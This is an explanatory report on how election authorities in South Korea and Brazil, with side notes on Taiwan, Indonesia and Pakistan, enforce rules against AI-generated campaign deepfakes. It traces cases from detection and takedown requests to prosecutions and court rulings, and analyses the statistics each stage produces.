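# Can election authorities enforce bans on AI-generated campaign content?

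## What do the rules forbid, and what does enforcing them involve?

Synthetic media are images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media showing a person saying or doing something they did not, though the exact definition varies between election laws. Since 2023, several countries have written rules about such material for election campaigns. In December 2023, South Korea's parliament banned realistic AI campaign material in the period before an election. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which both writes election rules and judges cases under them, adopted a ban in February 2024. Authorities elsewhere have required only a label, or banned only material that deceives.

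One argument for special rules is that they could work faster than a defamation suit, which can take months. Jeon Chang-bae, an expert who spoke to The Korea Times (2024), described a worst case in which someone uploads a deepfake defaming a candidate the day before the vote, millions watch it, and neither journalists nor officials can check it before the polls open. A ban would help somewhat in that case, but only if someone could apply it within hours or days.

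### One video, from upload to verdict

Early in 2026 a would-be candidate for mayor of Nam District, in the South Korean city of Ulsan, posted a news-style video on social media in which an anchor reported that TIME magazine had picked him as the person to lead the district. The report was false, and the anchor's face and voice were AI-generated. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC) filed a criminal complaint on 9 February, and the man withdrew his candidacy on 23 February. *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (이, 2026) reports that on 3 December, six months after the 3 June election, the Ulsan District Court announced that it had fined him 2 million won (roughly $1,400).

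Somebody had to notice the video before any of this could happen. Commission staff and rival campaigns both watch social media for such posts. Financial News' *Chungbuk education superintendent candidate caught in fake photo controversy* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, the campaign of one candidate for education superintendent in North Chungcheong province drew attention to a composite photograph in which an opponent appeared to pose with a well-known film director. Monitoring works for public posts, but an AI-made picture of a Gwangju district mayor smiling beside the president circulated in a group of several hundred people on the messaging app KakaoTalk. The image in Financial News' *Gwangsan-gu Mayor Byeong-Kyu Park Appears with President Lee in Shelter Photo* (2025) came from a reader. If nobody in such a group objects, the authorities may never learn of the picture.

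An official then has to decide whether AI made the item and whether the law forbids it. To decide whether AI made it, the NEC's staff first look and listen, then run a detection program, then consult an AI expert, according to 김, who reported on the procedure for a Korean legal newspaper in April 2025. A detector can't help decide whether the item is unlawful. That was easy in the TIME case because the central claim was false and could be checked. It is harder with a supporter's flattering clip, and an NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why the commission is interfering with posts made "simply" out of fan support.

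The next step is a demand for removal. An election commission typically sends a deletion request, in which its staff ask the social network or web portal to take down a post they consider unlawful. These requests are quick and cheap because no judge has reviewed the post. How far they bind the platform varies by country. Where they aren't binding, the platform can decline, and the commission can then only go to the police or a court.

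Brazil's 2024 rules require platforms to obey the electoral court's orders to take down content and suspend accounts, and the material stays down after the election unless another ruling restores it (DFRLab, *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections*, 2024). Orders take up judges' time, and the person who posted the item can appeal against them. If platforms honour every request to remove content, the practical difference between requesting removal and ordering it shrinks, but a mistaken request can then remove lawful speech without a court having considered it.

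The platform then acts, sometimes late. On 13 May 2026, an AI image appeared online of a man resembling the parliamentary candidate Cho Kuk, seen from behind and carrying shopping bags through a market. Thousands had seen it by the time people learned that it was AI-generated. For the TIME video, Korea JoongAng Daily gives the dates of the complaint and the withdrawal, but not the date the video came down, which would be the most useful one for judging whether the ban protected voters.

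To punish a violation, authorities must identify who is responsible. The Ulsan candidate had posted the video himself, but Cho's campaign denied making the market picture, so it was unclear who had. Even when the culprit is known, the charge may have little to do with AI. After a man in his sixties posted a fabricated Facebook photograph of a Taipei mayoral candidate with a naked woman and drugs, Taiwanese prosecutors handled it as aggravated defamation. They deferred prosecution for two years and sent him to ten sessions of legal education, according to 서울신문's *시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?”…‘가짜 사진’ 퍼뜨린 60대男, 결국* (2026). In South Korea, prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2026 over a "deepfake" affair in the South Gyeongsang governor's campaign. In *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*, 정 (2026) lists charges of exchanging money over promotional videos and of meddling in the election as public officials.

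Prosecution also has a time limit, which for offences in South Korea's June election expired on 3 December, the day the Ulsan court announced its fine. By then, Ulsan's police had investigated 130 people for election offences of all kinds, 2.4 times as many as four years earlier (권, 2026, *울산 지방선거 사범 130명…4년 새 2.4배 급증*).

Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. A commission can find a post within an hour but misjudge it. A platform can delete a video without anyone ever tracing its maker, and a court can convict a maker long after the election.

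### Measuring each step

Four measures distinguish those failures. The share found is the proportion of banned items in circulation that an authority finds. Precision is the proportion of flagged items that are banned. Takedown time is the time between an item's publication and its removal. The share punished is the proportion of banned items whose maker receives a penalty.

An invented example shows how these measures relate. Suppose 1,000 banned posts circulate during a campaign. The authority flags 500 posts, of which 400 are banned and 100 are lawful, so the share found is 40% and precision is 80%. Platforms delete all 500, but they delete half of the banned ones only after most of their eventual viewers have watched them. The authority has therefore stopped 200 of the 1,000 in time, or 20%. If courts fine the makers of two of the posts, the share punished is 0.2%. A press release could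 accurately report 500 deletions, although 100 of those posts were lawful and 200 were banned posts deleted too late.

Real official figures tend to resemble those in that press release. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that by 20 May 2026 the NEC had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts connected with the June elections, and had made two criminal complaints and one request for investigation. The 8,832 corresponds to the 500 in the example, but nobody knows the figure that corresponds to the 1,000, so the share found is unknown. A rising count of requests may mean that there are more deepfakes or that more staff are looking for them.

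Takedown times also need careful reading, because some sources count from the removal request instead of from when the post went up. If a post is online for five days before an official notices it, and the platform removes it two hours after the request, the platform can accurately report two hours even though the post was up for about five days.

### Kinds of rule

A blackout window forbids certain synthetic media for a fixed period around a vote. South Korea's lasts 90 days and applies to everyone, including ordinary voters. It bans making, editing, sharing, screening or posting AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality.

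Outside those 90 days, South Korea requires material made or altered by AI to carry a label saying so. The first fines under this rule came in December 2025 in the small city of Andong, over an AI-made song praising the head of a local government. 이 (2025) reported that the local election commission fined both the song's maker and a person who had shared it in a group chat. Each had to pay 5 million won, about $3,400 at the exchange rate given in MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025).

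Timing matters much less under an outright ban. Brazil's 2024 resolution prohibited synthetic audio and video that create or alter a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applied even if the person had consented, was dead, or was fictitious. Other AI-made campaign material remained lawful if it was labeled.

Other laws forbid only deceptive content. The research centre of Taiwan's Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署法學研究中心) describes one such provision in a guide for prosecutors, *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023). It punishes anyone who spreads rumours or falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated, where this is enough to harm the public or another person. The provision covers false claims in a leaflet as well as deepfakes.

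Finally, some rules apply only to campaigns. Indonesia's rule on candidate photographs is one example, and Brazil's rule was almost as narrow in 2024. DFRLab noted that the Brazilian resolution focused on media produced by campaigns and did not settle how to treat material from unaffiliated supporters.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who must obey | Period | Penalty | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
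| Blackout window | South Korea | Everyone | 90 days before the vote, to election day | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10–50 million won | NEC, police and courts |
| Outright ban | Brazil, 2024 rules | Mainly campaigns; platforms must obey removal orders | Pre-campaign and campaign | Removal; loss of candidacy | TSE |
| Labelling rule | South Korea | Makers and sharers | Outside the 90 days | Fine of up to 10 million won | Election commissions |
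| Deceptive content only | Taiwan | Everyone | No fixed window | Up to 5 years in prison | Prosecutors and courts |
| Campaigns only | Indonesia | Candidates and parties | Election campaigns | None in the ruling itself | Existing election bodies |

A country can have several of these rules at once, which makes its enforcement record easy to misread. South Korea's 90-day ban for the June 2026 elections began on 5 March, so it did not cover the TIME video, which had drawn a complaint in February. The court convicted the video's maker under another provision, which sets heavier penalties for false statements that use deepfakes. Korea JoongAng Daily called the February complaint the first report to police since the deepfake provisions entered the election law. But the NEC had filed a complaint against three YouTube channel operators under the 90-day ban in May 2025, and Asia Business Daily's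 *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* called that the first. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different provisions.

### What the definitions cover

"Hard to distinguish from reality" is a test of how an item looks, "intended to deceive" of what its maker wanted, and "made with AI" of the tool used. An item can meet one of these tests and fail another.

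The May 2025 complaint included images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms, sitting in cells. The NEC considered them realistic enough to fall under the ban. But because the candidates were campaigning in public that same week, a prosecutor who had to prove an intention to deceive would have had a much weaker case. According to 김, when the NEC warned voters about AI campaigning in April 2025, it mentioned the fashion for profile pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. An AI-generated picture of a candidate in that style would fall under a rule requiring labels on everything made with AI, but not under South Korea's ban as worded, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A rule confined to AI also does not cover a convincing fake made by hand in ordinary photo-editing software, however many people it fools.

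The same difference matters for labels. An honest, prominent label removes much of the deception, but the picture still looks as real as before. South Korea's interior minister took this view in April 2026, inside the blackout window, when he said that campaigning with AI was illegal whether labelled or not (Asia Business Daily, *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished*, 2026). Taken literally, his statement went further than the statute, which covers only realistic material.

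The definitions are hardest to apply to retouched portraits, because the person is real and the picture started as a real photograph. Indonesia's Constitutional Court considered such portraits in a case brought by a voter, Gugum Ridho Putra. The country's 2017 election law includes a candidate's "personal image" in its definition of campaigning, and Gugum objected that nothing in the law stopped candidates from using AI to retouch their pictures beyond recognition. On 2 January 2025 the court partly agreed, ruling that candidates' pictures of themselves must be original, up to date and not "excessively" manipulated with AI, according to its own account, MKRI's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025). The judges reasoned that a misleading picture damages a voter's ability to make an informed choice. They refused a request to add "without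 digital manipulation" to the article on campaign materials, saying this would amount to making new law.

The resulting rule fits none of the three tests neatly. An unedited photograph from fifteen years ago breaks it because the photograph is out of date, even if no AI was used. Using AI to smooth a few wrinkles is apparently acceptable, but the ruling sets no threshold for when manipulation becomes excessive. A detector does not help much, because it can at best show that AI altered the picture, and the legal question is how much. Brazil's 2024 resolution dealt with the same difficulty by exempting adjustments that improve image or sound quality. That is more lenient towards campaigns, but someone still has to decide when an edit goes beyond improving the picture and changes the person's face.

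### Pakistan's draft

Such rules are still spreading. In October 2026 the Election Commission of Pakistan published draft amendments to its codes of conduct for parties, media organisations and election observers. The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes rule amendments to curb AI misuse during polls* (2026) reports 12 amendments, although its own breakdown adds up to 13.

The draft combines several of the approaches described above. It would bar parties, candidates, their agents and supporters from making or sharing AI material "likely to deceive voters" about its authenticity, according to Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026). This test depends on the material's probable effect on its audience, which is easier to prove than the maker's intention. Material that AI generated or substantially altered would need a conspicuous label, and robocalls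 would have to disclose any cloned voice at the start. Parties would also have to keep records of all their AI campaign content and hand them over on demand, which could reduce the commission's guesswork about what AI had made.

Another clause goes well beyond deception and would prohibit deepfakes that are false, derogatory or defamatory towards candidates, party leaders, election officials, judges, the armed forces or other state functionaries. According to The Express Tribune, the media version also covers fabrications meant to ridicule such people, so clearly labelled satire of a general could be unlawful.

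Three existing agencies would monitor the media for unlabelled content and report to the commission. Media organisations and social media platforms would have to take down or relabel offending items "promptly" once the commission or another regulator directed them to. Neither newspaper's report mentions a deadline in hours. The commission took comments on the draft until 20 November 2026.

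## What happened under South Korea's 90-day ban?

During the presidential campaign of early 2022, South Korea's conservative People Power Party published a series of videos called "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", in which an AI-generated avatar of its candidate gave cheeky answers to questions people sent in. Lee Jun-seok, then the party's leader, introduced the series, which was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, such videos looked more like a campaign innovation than a regulatory problem at the time.

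Yoon won, and before the local elections that June some of his party's candidates used the avatar to make videos in which the new president appeared to endorse them. The endorsements were fake, but the election law set no penalty for making them, so the NEC had little power to act.

In November 2023, members of the National Assembly's special committee on political reform at first leaned towards broadly allowing AI-generated campaign material if it was clearly labelled, and they discussed how much money AI could save candidates. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who has since become leader of the People Power Party, then argued that fake videos were difficult to define in law and that there was wide scope for abuse. His argument helped turn the committee towards a blanket ban in the run-up to elections, and parliament passed the ban in December.

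The committee had looked at a Californian law that restricted election deepfakes for 60 days before a vote. It settled on 90 days, the same period as in an older Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own legislative work before a general election. The committee therefore seems to have based the length more on legislative habit than on any estimate of how long a deepfake keeps influencing voters.

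### The terms of Article 82-8

The ban became Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove that AI produced the material, that it is difficult to distinguish from reality, and that the person made or spread it to campaign during the 90 days. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly $7,000 to $34,000.

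Prosecutors do not have to prove that the material was false or deceived anyone. If a party released the AI Yoon series today, it would probably be committing a crime, because it would be using realistic AI video of its own candidate to campaign in the weeks before a vote. Labeling the videos as AI-generated would help only if the party released them outside the 90-day period.

The separate provision on deepfake falsehoods, which the Ulsan court applied to the TIME video, is also in force outside the 90 days. The maker of a realistic AI video can therefore be penalized for breaking the ban, omitting a label, or including a falsehood, and each has its own penalty.

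### How the NEC finds posts and what it does with them

The April 2024 general election was the first with the ban in force. The NEC requested the deletion of 388 deepfakes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Another count found 387, but it stops on 9 April, the day before the vote, which may explain the difference. The commission did not file a criminal complaint against anyone who made or spread them.

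The NEC assigned about 500 people to monitoring for the presidential election of 3 June 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*, some belonged to a new special response team on false information and slander, which started full-scale work on 9 April. The rest worked in "cyber fair election support teams" at the election commissions of the 17 provinces and metropolitan cities. On 26 March someone had posted a video of Lee Jae-myung, the former leader of the Democratic Party, locked in a police cell, and fake videos mocking two People Power Party politicians were already spreading on the big discussion boards.

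The monitors mainly searched those boards. When they found a fake video that could affect the election, they asked the site to block or delete it immediately. The NEC can't delete anything itself, so whoever runs the site initially decides what to do. For nearly every post, the commission takes no action beyond the request. If staff suspect that the person responsible acted deliberately, they can open an internal investigation, which may lead to a warning, a request that the police investigate, or a criminal complaint.

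The NEC rarely went further than requesting deletion in the 2026 local elections. By 20 May, it had made 8,832 deletion requests, issued 32 warnings, asked for one investigation and filed two complaints, which is about one stronger measure for every 250 requests. It reserved these measures for cases it considered intentional or malicious.

The National Election Commission (NEC) prepared earlier this time. A special response team of 440 people had been working on false information and defamation since December 2025, six months before the vote. In March, Ahn (2026) reported in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* that a government detection model would be ready for the June vote. In May, an NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly relied on the program, called Aegis.

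The NEC's total for the presidential election was 10,510 deletion requests, 27 times the figure for 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* gives a count of 10,319 for the local elections by 27 May, a week before polling day. That was 1,487 more than on 20 May. At that pace, about 210 a day, the total would have passed the presidential one on 28 May and reached roughly 11,800 by the vote. This is an extrapolation, since the statistics that police and prosecutors published after the election do not include a final count of deletion requests.

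### The man in the market

The market picture of a man resembling Cho Kuk appeared well within the 90-day ban period. It had thousands of views, and its maker is unknown. The man wore a jacket of the Rebuilding Korea Party, which Cho leads. Cho was standing in a parliamentary by-election in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul.

The image meets most of the conditions in Article 82-8. AI made it, people took it for a photograph, and somebody posted it three weeks before a vote. The remaining condition is that its purpose was to campaign. It would meet that condition if a supporter made it to show Cho as a man of the people, or if an opponent made it to accuse him of fakery later. But someone may have just wanted to see what an image generator could do. Without knowing who made it, an investigator has nobody to charge and very little evidence of its purpose.

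A deletion request avoids this difficulty because the NEC can send one without knowing whose post it is, which probably largely explains why the commission relies on requests so heavily. Some politicians think even this is too much. They point out that AI makes campaigning cheaper, and they consider it unrealistic to police each item that supporters make on their own initiative.

### Four "first" cases

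The NEC filed its complaint against the three YouTube channel operators on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election. According to Asia Business Daily, the commission accused them of posting the prison-uniform images 35 times on discussion boards and of publishing ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. It also suspected them of spreading deepfakes through their personal accounts. This was the first complaint under the 90-day ban, almost a year and a half after parliament passed it.

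MLex called the fines in Andong, announced on 22 December 2025, the first enforcement of the deepfake rules. This is fair if enforcement means a penalty, because the earlier complaint against the YouTubers only asked investigators to act. The local election commission imposed the Andong fines itself.

Korea JoongAng Daily names the maker of the fake TIME report as Park Seong-jin. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes him as the first candidate reported to police over a deepfake containing false information. The complaint was the first specifically under the provision on deepfake falsehoods, according to 이, who covered the verdict in December.

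Police in Ulsan announced on 4 December 2026 that they had applied the charge of campaigning with deepfakes for the first time and had referred two people to prosecutors, 권 reported. Police elsewhere in the country had already brought such cases after the 2025 election.

The Ulsan court's fine of 2 million won is the only criminal penalty that can be matched to a particular video. 이 does not name the defendant, but the fake TIME cover and the charge match the complaint against Park. On 26 February, less than three weeks after that complaint, the acting prosecutor general had promised to seek "strict punishment" for people who made deepfakes about the elections, and the acting head of the police had promised zero tolerance. The fine was less than half of the 5 million won that each of the two people in Andong had to pay for a missing label, although theirs was an administrative penalty without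 a criminal conviction. If the video had gone up after 5 March and the court had convicted its maker under the 90-day ban, the minimum fine would have been 10 million won.

### What the police and prosecutors did

The police worked on many more cases than the NEC sent them. By polling day they had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen of the cases involved video, 15 involved still images and one involved a voice. The 51 people were about 1.2% of the 4,191 suspects the police had recorded for election offences of all kinds. On 1 June, Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate 304 Local Election Offenses... "Eight AI-Related Cases* reported that eight of the 304 cases under investigation in Seoul involved AI. The city's police commissioner said his force had prepared for a large number of AI cases, but there had been fewer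 than it feared.

Kim, in *Police crack down on 4,191 election law violators in local vote*, reports how the police cases as a whole began. More than half of the suspects, 2,365 people, were identified through formal complaints or accusations, and only 412, or 9.8%, through election commission referrals. No such breakdown exists for deepfakes alone, but the NEC had referred just three matters to the police by 20 May, and two weeks later the police had 32 cases. Unless the commission referred many more in those two weeks, most of these cases must have reached the police some other way, probably from rival candidates and members of the public. Deletion and prosecution in South Korea therefore look fairly separate, with the NEC handling thousands of posts and the police mostly handling people accused by someone other than the NEC.

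The police kept investigating after the vote, and the number of deepfake suspects rose from 51 to 87 by the deadline of 3 December. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reported the next day that the police had referred 26 of the 87 to prosecutors. That is 30%, close to the 32% for all election offences. After the 2025 presidential election, the police had investigated 26 people over deepfakes and referred three. The NEC had reported three YouTubers in that campaign, but 최 does not say whether they were the three the police referred.

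| | 2025 presidential election | 2026 local elections |
|---|---|---|
| NEC staff on monitoring | About 500 | About 440 |
| Deletion requests | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| NEC complaints | One, against three people, by 29 May | Two by 20 May, plus one request for investigation |
| People the police investigated over deepfakes | 26 | 87 |
| People the police referred to prosecutors | 3 | 26 |

The rise from 26 suspects to 87 does not mean that the offence tripled. The 2026 elections were the first in which the police, after a change to criminal procedure, investigated every election offence themselves, and they investigated twice as many people for all offences as in the previous local elections. A local election also has far more contests than a presidential one, and so more candidates with a reason to make a fake video or complain about one.

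The number of deletion requests and the number of suspects are also hard to compare, because requests refer to posts, police figures refer to people, and one person can be responsible for dozens of posts. In 2026, there were 397 requests for every person referred to prosecutors, counting requests only up to 27 May. The three YouTubers were accused of making at least 45 posts, or about 15 each. Even if all 26 people referred to prosecutors had made that many, they would account for about 390 posts, or less than 4% of the requests. The people who made the rest had a post deleted at most, and some of them received a warning.

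It is not yet clear how many of the 26 will be punished. Prosecutors indicted 1,947 people for offences connected with the June elections, according to 윤 (2026), in *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*. Of these, 254 were charged with smearing opponents or spreading falsehoods, and 515 with offences involving money or gifts. The prosecutors' totals do not list deepfakes separately. The police had referred 2,583 people for offences of all kinds, so if prosecutors indicted the deepfake suspects at the same rate as everyone else, about 20 of the 26 will stand trial. The time limit applies to indictment, so those trials can run well into 2027.

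### The videos that were not realistic enough

The most serious deepfake allegation of the 2026 elections involved the campaign of the governor of South Gyeongsang province. Investigators suspected four people, including current and former provincial officials, of telling a campaign worker to make deepfake videos attacking the governor's opponent, Kim Kyoung-soo of the Democratic Party, and of supplying internal material from the provincial government.

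Prosecutors wanted to detain the four, but the Changwon District Court refused all four warrants on 28 August. 주 (2026), in *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 4명 영장 기각*, reported that the judge refused them because investigators had already secured much of the evidence and the suspects had a right to defend themselves. In November the police dropped the deepfake part of the case. They had concluded that the videos were not difficult to distinguish from reality, according to 이 (2026), in *'선거법 위반' 박완수 지사 불송치...캠프 12명 송치*. They also decided not to refer the governor, because they lacked direct evidence against him.

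They did refer 12 other people. Ten of them were indicted over payments and meddling by officials, as 정 reported in December. All of these acts would be illegal even if the campaign had filmed the videos instead of generating them with AI.

The police decision follows from the wording of the ban. Article 82-8 does not cover an attack video that looks somewhat artificial, however unfair it is, so a campaign can avoid the ban by making its videos look that way. Jang had warned the committee in 2023 that fake videos were hard to define. Parliament responded by banning them instead of requiring labels, but a ban needs a definition just as much as a labeling rule does. Under the standard "difficult to distinguish from reality", monitors, police officers and eventually judges have to decide how realistic a fake must be. Their answer may well depend on whether they watch it on a phone or a large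 screen, and on how many AI videos they have seen before.

In May 2026, Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expected the standards to become clearer as court rulings accumulated over several elections. The Ulsan verdict is unlikely to help much with this question, because the court could establish that the claim about TIME was untrue without deciding how lifelike the newsreader was.

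## What happened under Brazil's outright ban?

The judges who wrote Brazil's ban also decide how realistic a deepfake must be to fall under it, whereas South Korea's police, prosecutors and judges have to interpret a ban that parliament wrote.

### How the court makes its rules

Brazil's electoral code and its 1997 elections law allow the TSE's seven justices to issue instructions for carrying out electoral law. They must finish these instructions by 5 March of an election year. Santano explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* that the justices wrote rules on AI because Congress had passed none. One justice argued that this arrangement let the court respond faster than the ordinary legislative process could, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

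Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) took 11 weeks to prepare the rules for the 2026 general election. In mid-December 2025 the court's president asked Justice Kassio Nunes Marques to coordinate the drafting. The court held a public hearing on 4 February and received 326 suggestions on the advertising rules. On 2 March the justices unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026).

The same justices then apply the rules. When a party complains about a post in a presidential race, a single justice can order its removal, and the full court later confirms or overturns the order. In municipal elections, local judges and regional electoral courts hear the cases first. Since 2024 the TSE has run a centre that connects its technical staff with federal prosecutors, the federal police and the main platforms to speed up screening and removal, according to an interview in Correio Braziliense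 (2026).

Congress could replace the rules with a statute. Until it does, the justices are interpreting rules they wrote themselves, and a campaign may learn what a vague phrase means only when the court decides a case about it.

### The 2024 resolution

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) added two important articles to the court's rules on campaign advertising. Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for an advertisement with AI-made images or sound to state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and to name the technology. The statement goes at the start of an audio clip, on a still image as a watermark, and on every page of printed material. Campaigns don't have to label logos or the familiar composite pictures in which a candidate appears to stand beside an ally.

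The first paragraph of Article 9-C bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads facts that are plainly untrue or taken out of context and could damage the election. The article also bans deepfakes, whether or not they spread a falsehood, and even if the person depicted consented. The deepfake ban covers only audio and video, so a faked photograph generally breaks the AI rules only if it spreads a falsehood or lacks a label.

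A breach of Article 9-C counts as abuse of political power. The court can cancel a candidate's registration or, after the election, take away the seat. These penalties threaten a politician who expects to win much more than a fine would.

A properly labeled AI-generated video of a candidate satisfies Article 9-B, but Article 9-C, read literally, still bans it because it creates the image of a living person. The electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes object in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar content differently. Deepfake software used to need an existing video to alter, but generative AI can now produce the same result without one, so they see little sense in separate rules for the two.

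The resolution also created a public register of TSE removal decisions, though only for falsehoods that threaten the electoral process. The court can require platforms to report when a post went up and how much engagement it had received when they removed it. The public can see the removal date and the engagement, but the court keeps the posting time confidential, so outsiders can't use the register to work out how long a post stayed up.

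### What observers found in 2024

The ban's first test was the October 2024 municipal elections, held in 5,568 municipalities. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* describes what its researchers found between 1 May and 27 October, the day of the runoff.

Researchers had no reliable way to search for synthetic media directly, so they looked for people talking about it. They tracked the Portuguese terms for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" on websites, blogs, X, Facebook and Instagram. They also analysed messages in 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics and followed 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in the state capitals.

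Researchers found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in 67 cities, 65 of them involving candidates for mayor. There were 48 videos, 17 audio clips and six still images, and the researchers could not establish the format of the other seven. WhatsApp was the most common platform, with 25 cases, followed by Instagram with 13. Twenty-seven deepfakes accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Ten imitated journalists or news programmes, eight misled people about political events, and five were pornographic images of women running for office. Eight were satirical or humorous.

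Some of the videos came from candidates themselves. Ricardo Lages, a candidate for mayor of Itapecuru Mirim, posted one in which a fake version of William Bonner, the anchor of Brazil's most-watched news programme, promised great news from the Lages campaign. Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted two AI-generated clips of himself dancing to his campaign jingles. Read literally, Article 9-C banned all three videos, although the dancing clips could have misled hardly anyone.

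People had reported 49 of the 78 cases (63%) to the authorities. The true share of deepfakes reported was probably much lower, because the researchers could count a deepfake only after somebody had called it one, which excludes any that fooled everyone who saw them. Some of the 78 may also have been authentic, since experts could not determine whether one recording in Fortaleza was fake.

Even judges were unsure what counted as a deepfake. In Gravataí, one judge ordered a candidate to remove a supposed deepfake that showed his opponents as clowns, and another then ruled that it was only a crude montage. The deepfake ban didn't cover it anyway, because it was a still picture.

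Santano's results look quite different. She used data from an observation mission by Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election-monitoring group she coordinates. The mission watched only TikTok, from 4 September to 28 October 2024, because in August Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The mission's staff searched for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "elections", followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media outlets, and ran suspicious clips through TrueMedia, a free detection program.

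They ended up with 20 TikTok clips that they suspected of using AI. Most were humorous or satirical, and Santano judged that none had enough impact to affect a contest. She concluded that the TSE's rules suited the problem, at least for now. Twenty clips are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since TikTok accounted for only three of DFRLab's 78 cases.

Researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's communication school came closer to Santano's view. They found that most AI-generated content that gained traction in 2024 was satirical and easy to identify, according to The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026).

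These findings could all be right. A candidate who hears a recording of himself taking a bribe is likely to call it a deepfake in public, and people who enjoy a joke video have no reason to, so a search for the word "deepfake" finds mostly accusations. A search for popular public clips finds mostly jokes. A false accusation may also do its damage in just a few WhatsApp groups in one town, and it would then never count as content that gained traction.

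### The March 2026 changes

AI-made fakes became more common between the two elections. The fact-checking agency Lupa recorded about four times as many in 2025 as in 2024 (a 308% increase), according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The increase came even though Brazil held no regular elections in 2025.

The main addition to the rules in March 2026 was a blackout window. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may post, repost or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labeled. Nunes Marques told the other justices that the aim was to keep "unwelcome surprises" out of the most critical period of the election.

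In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) presume that the court had a recent case from Argentina in mind. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival. A video released that late can mislead voters even if it is taken down quickly.

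But Boselli and colleagues, who work for three Brazilian civil-society groups, doubted that the window added anything. If Article 9-C already bans every synthetic video of a person in campaign advertising, most of what the window forbids was illegal all year. The window adds much more if the article covers only deepfakes that look authentic, because the window also covers obvious cartoons. They pointed out that the electoral courts had not settled which reading was correct, and that the court had left the definition unchanged in March.

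The word "new" also seems to allow a clip posted four days before the vote to stay online throughout the window. The exemption for improving picture or sound quality refers to the labelling duty, not the window, so a campaign that uses AI to clean up the sound on a genuine speech could arguably break the rule by posting it on the eve of the vote.

Another new article lets the judge reverse the burden of proof if it would be excessively hard for the complainant to show that a recording is manipulated. The person who posted it then has to show how and at what stage they used AI, and that the information is true. This makes sense when a campaign made the video and has the original files. Boselli and colleagues worry about people who shared a clip and don't have those files, and about candidates who use the rule to attack authentic recordings. Someone who filmed a real event on a phone may have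 no way to prove that they didn't use AI.

The resolution also made platforms jointly liable if they fail to remove banned synthetic content immediately, and it prohibited chatbots from recommending candidates. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the rules apply to candidates and parties. They may also apply to ordinary voters, because the provision on voters' posts now also refers to Article 9-C.

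In August the court tried to stop some fakes before they were made. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced an agreement with ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, to create a list of "prohibited voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities. The agreement does not bind other voice-cloning companies.

### A football match on Instagram

Electoral court decisions on deepfakes rose 356% in 2026, according to an observatory at IDP, a university in Brasília, and the legal database company Jusbrasil. They identified 403 such decisions since 2020, Correio do Povo reported in *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*.

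A rise of 356% means 4.56 times as many decisions. If the 403 decisions include both those from 2026 and those from the earlier comparison period, there were at most about 330 in 2026 and 72 in the earlier period. The increase would be striking if the earlier period were 2024, the last election year, but much less so if it were 2025. The number of decisions also doesn't show how often complainants won, because a court can rule on a deepfake and leave the video online.

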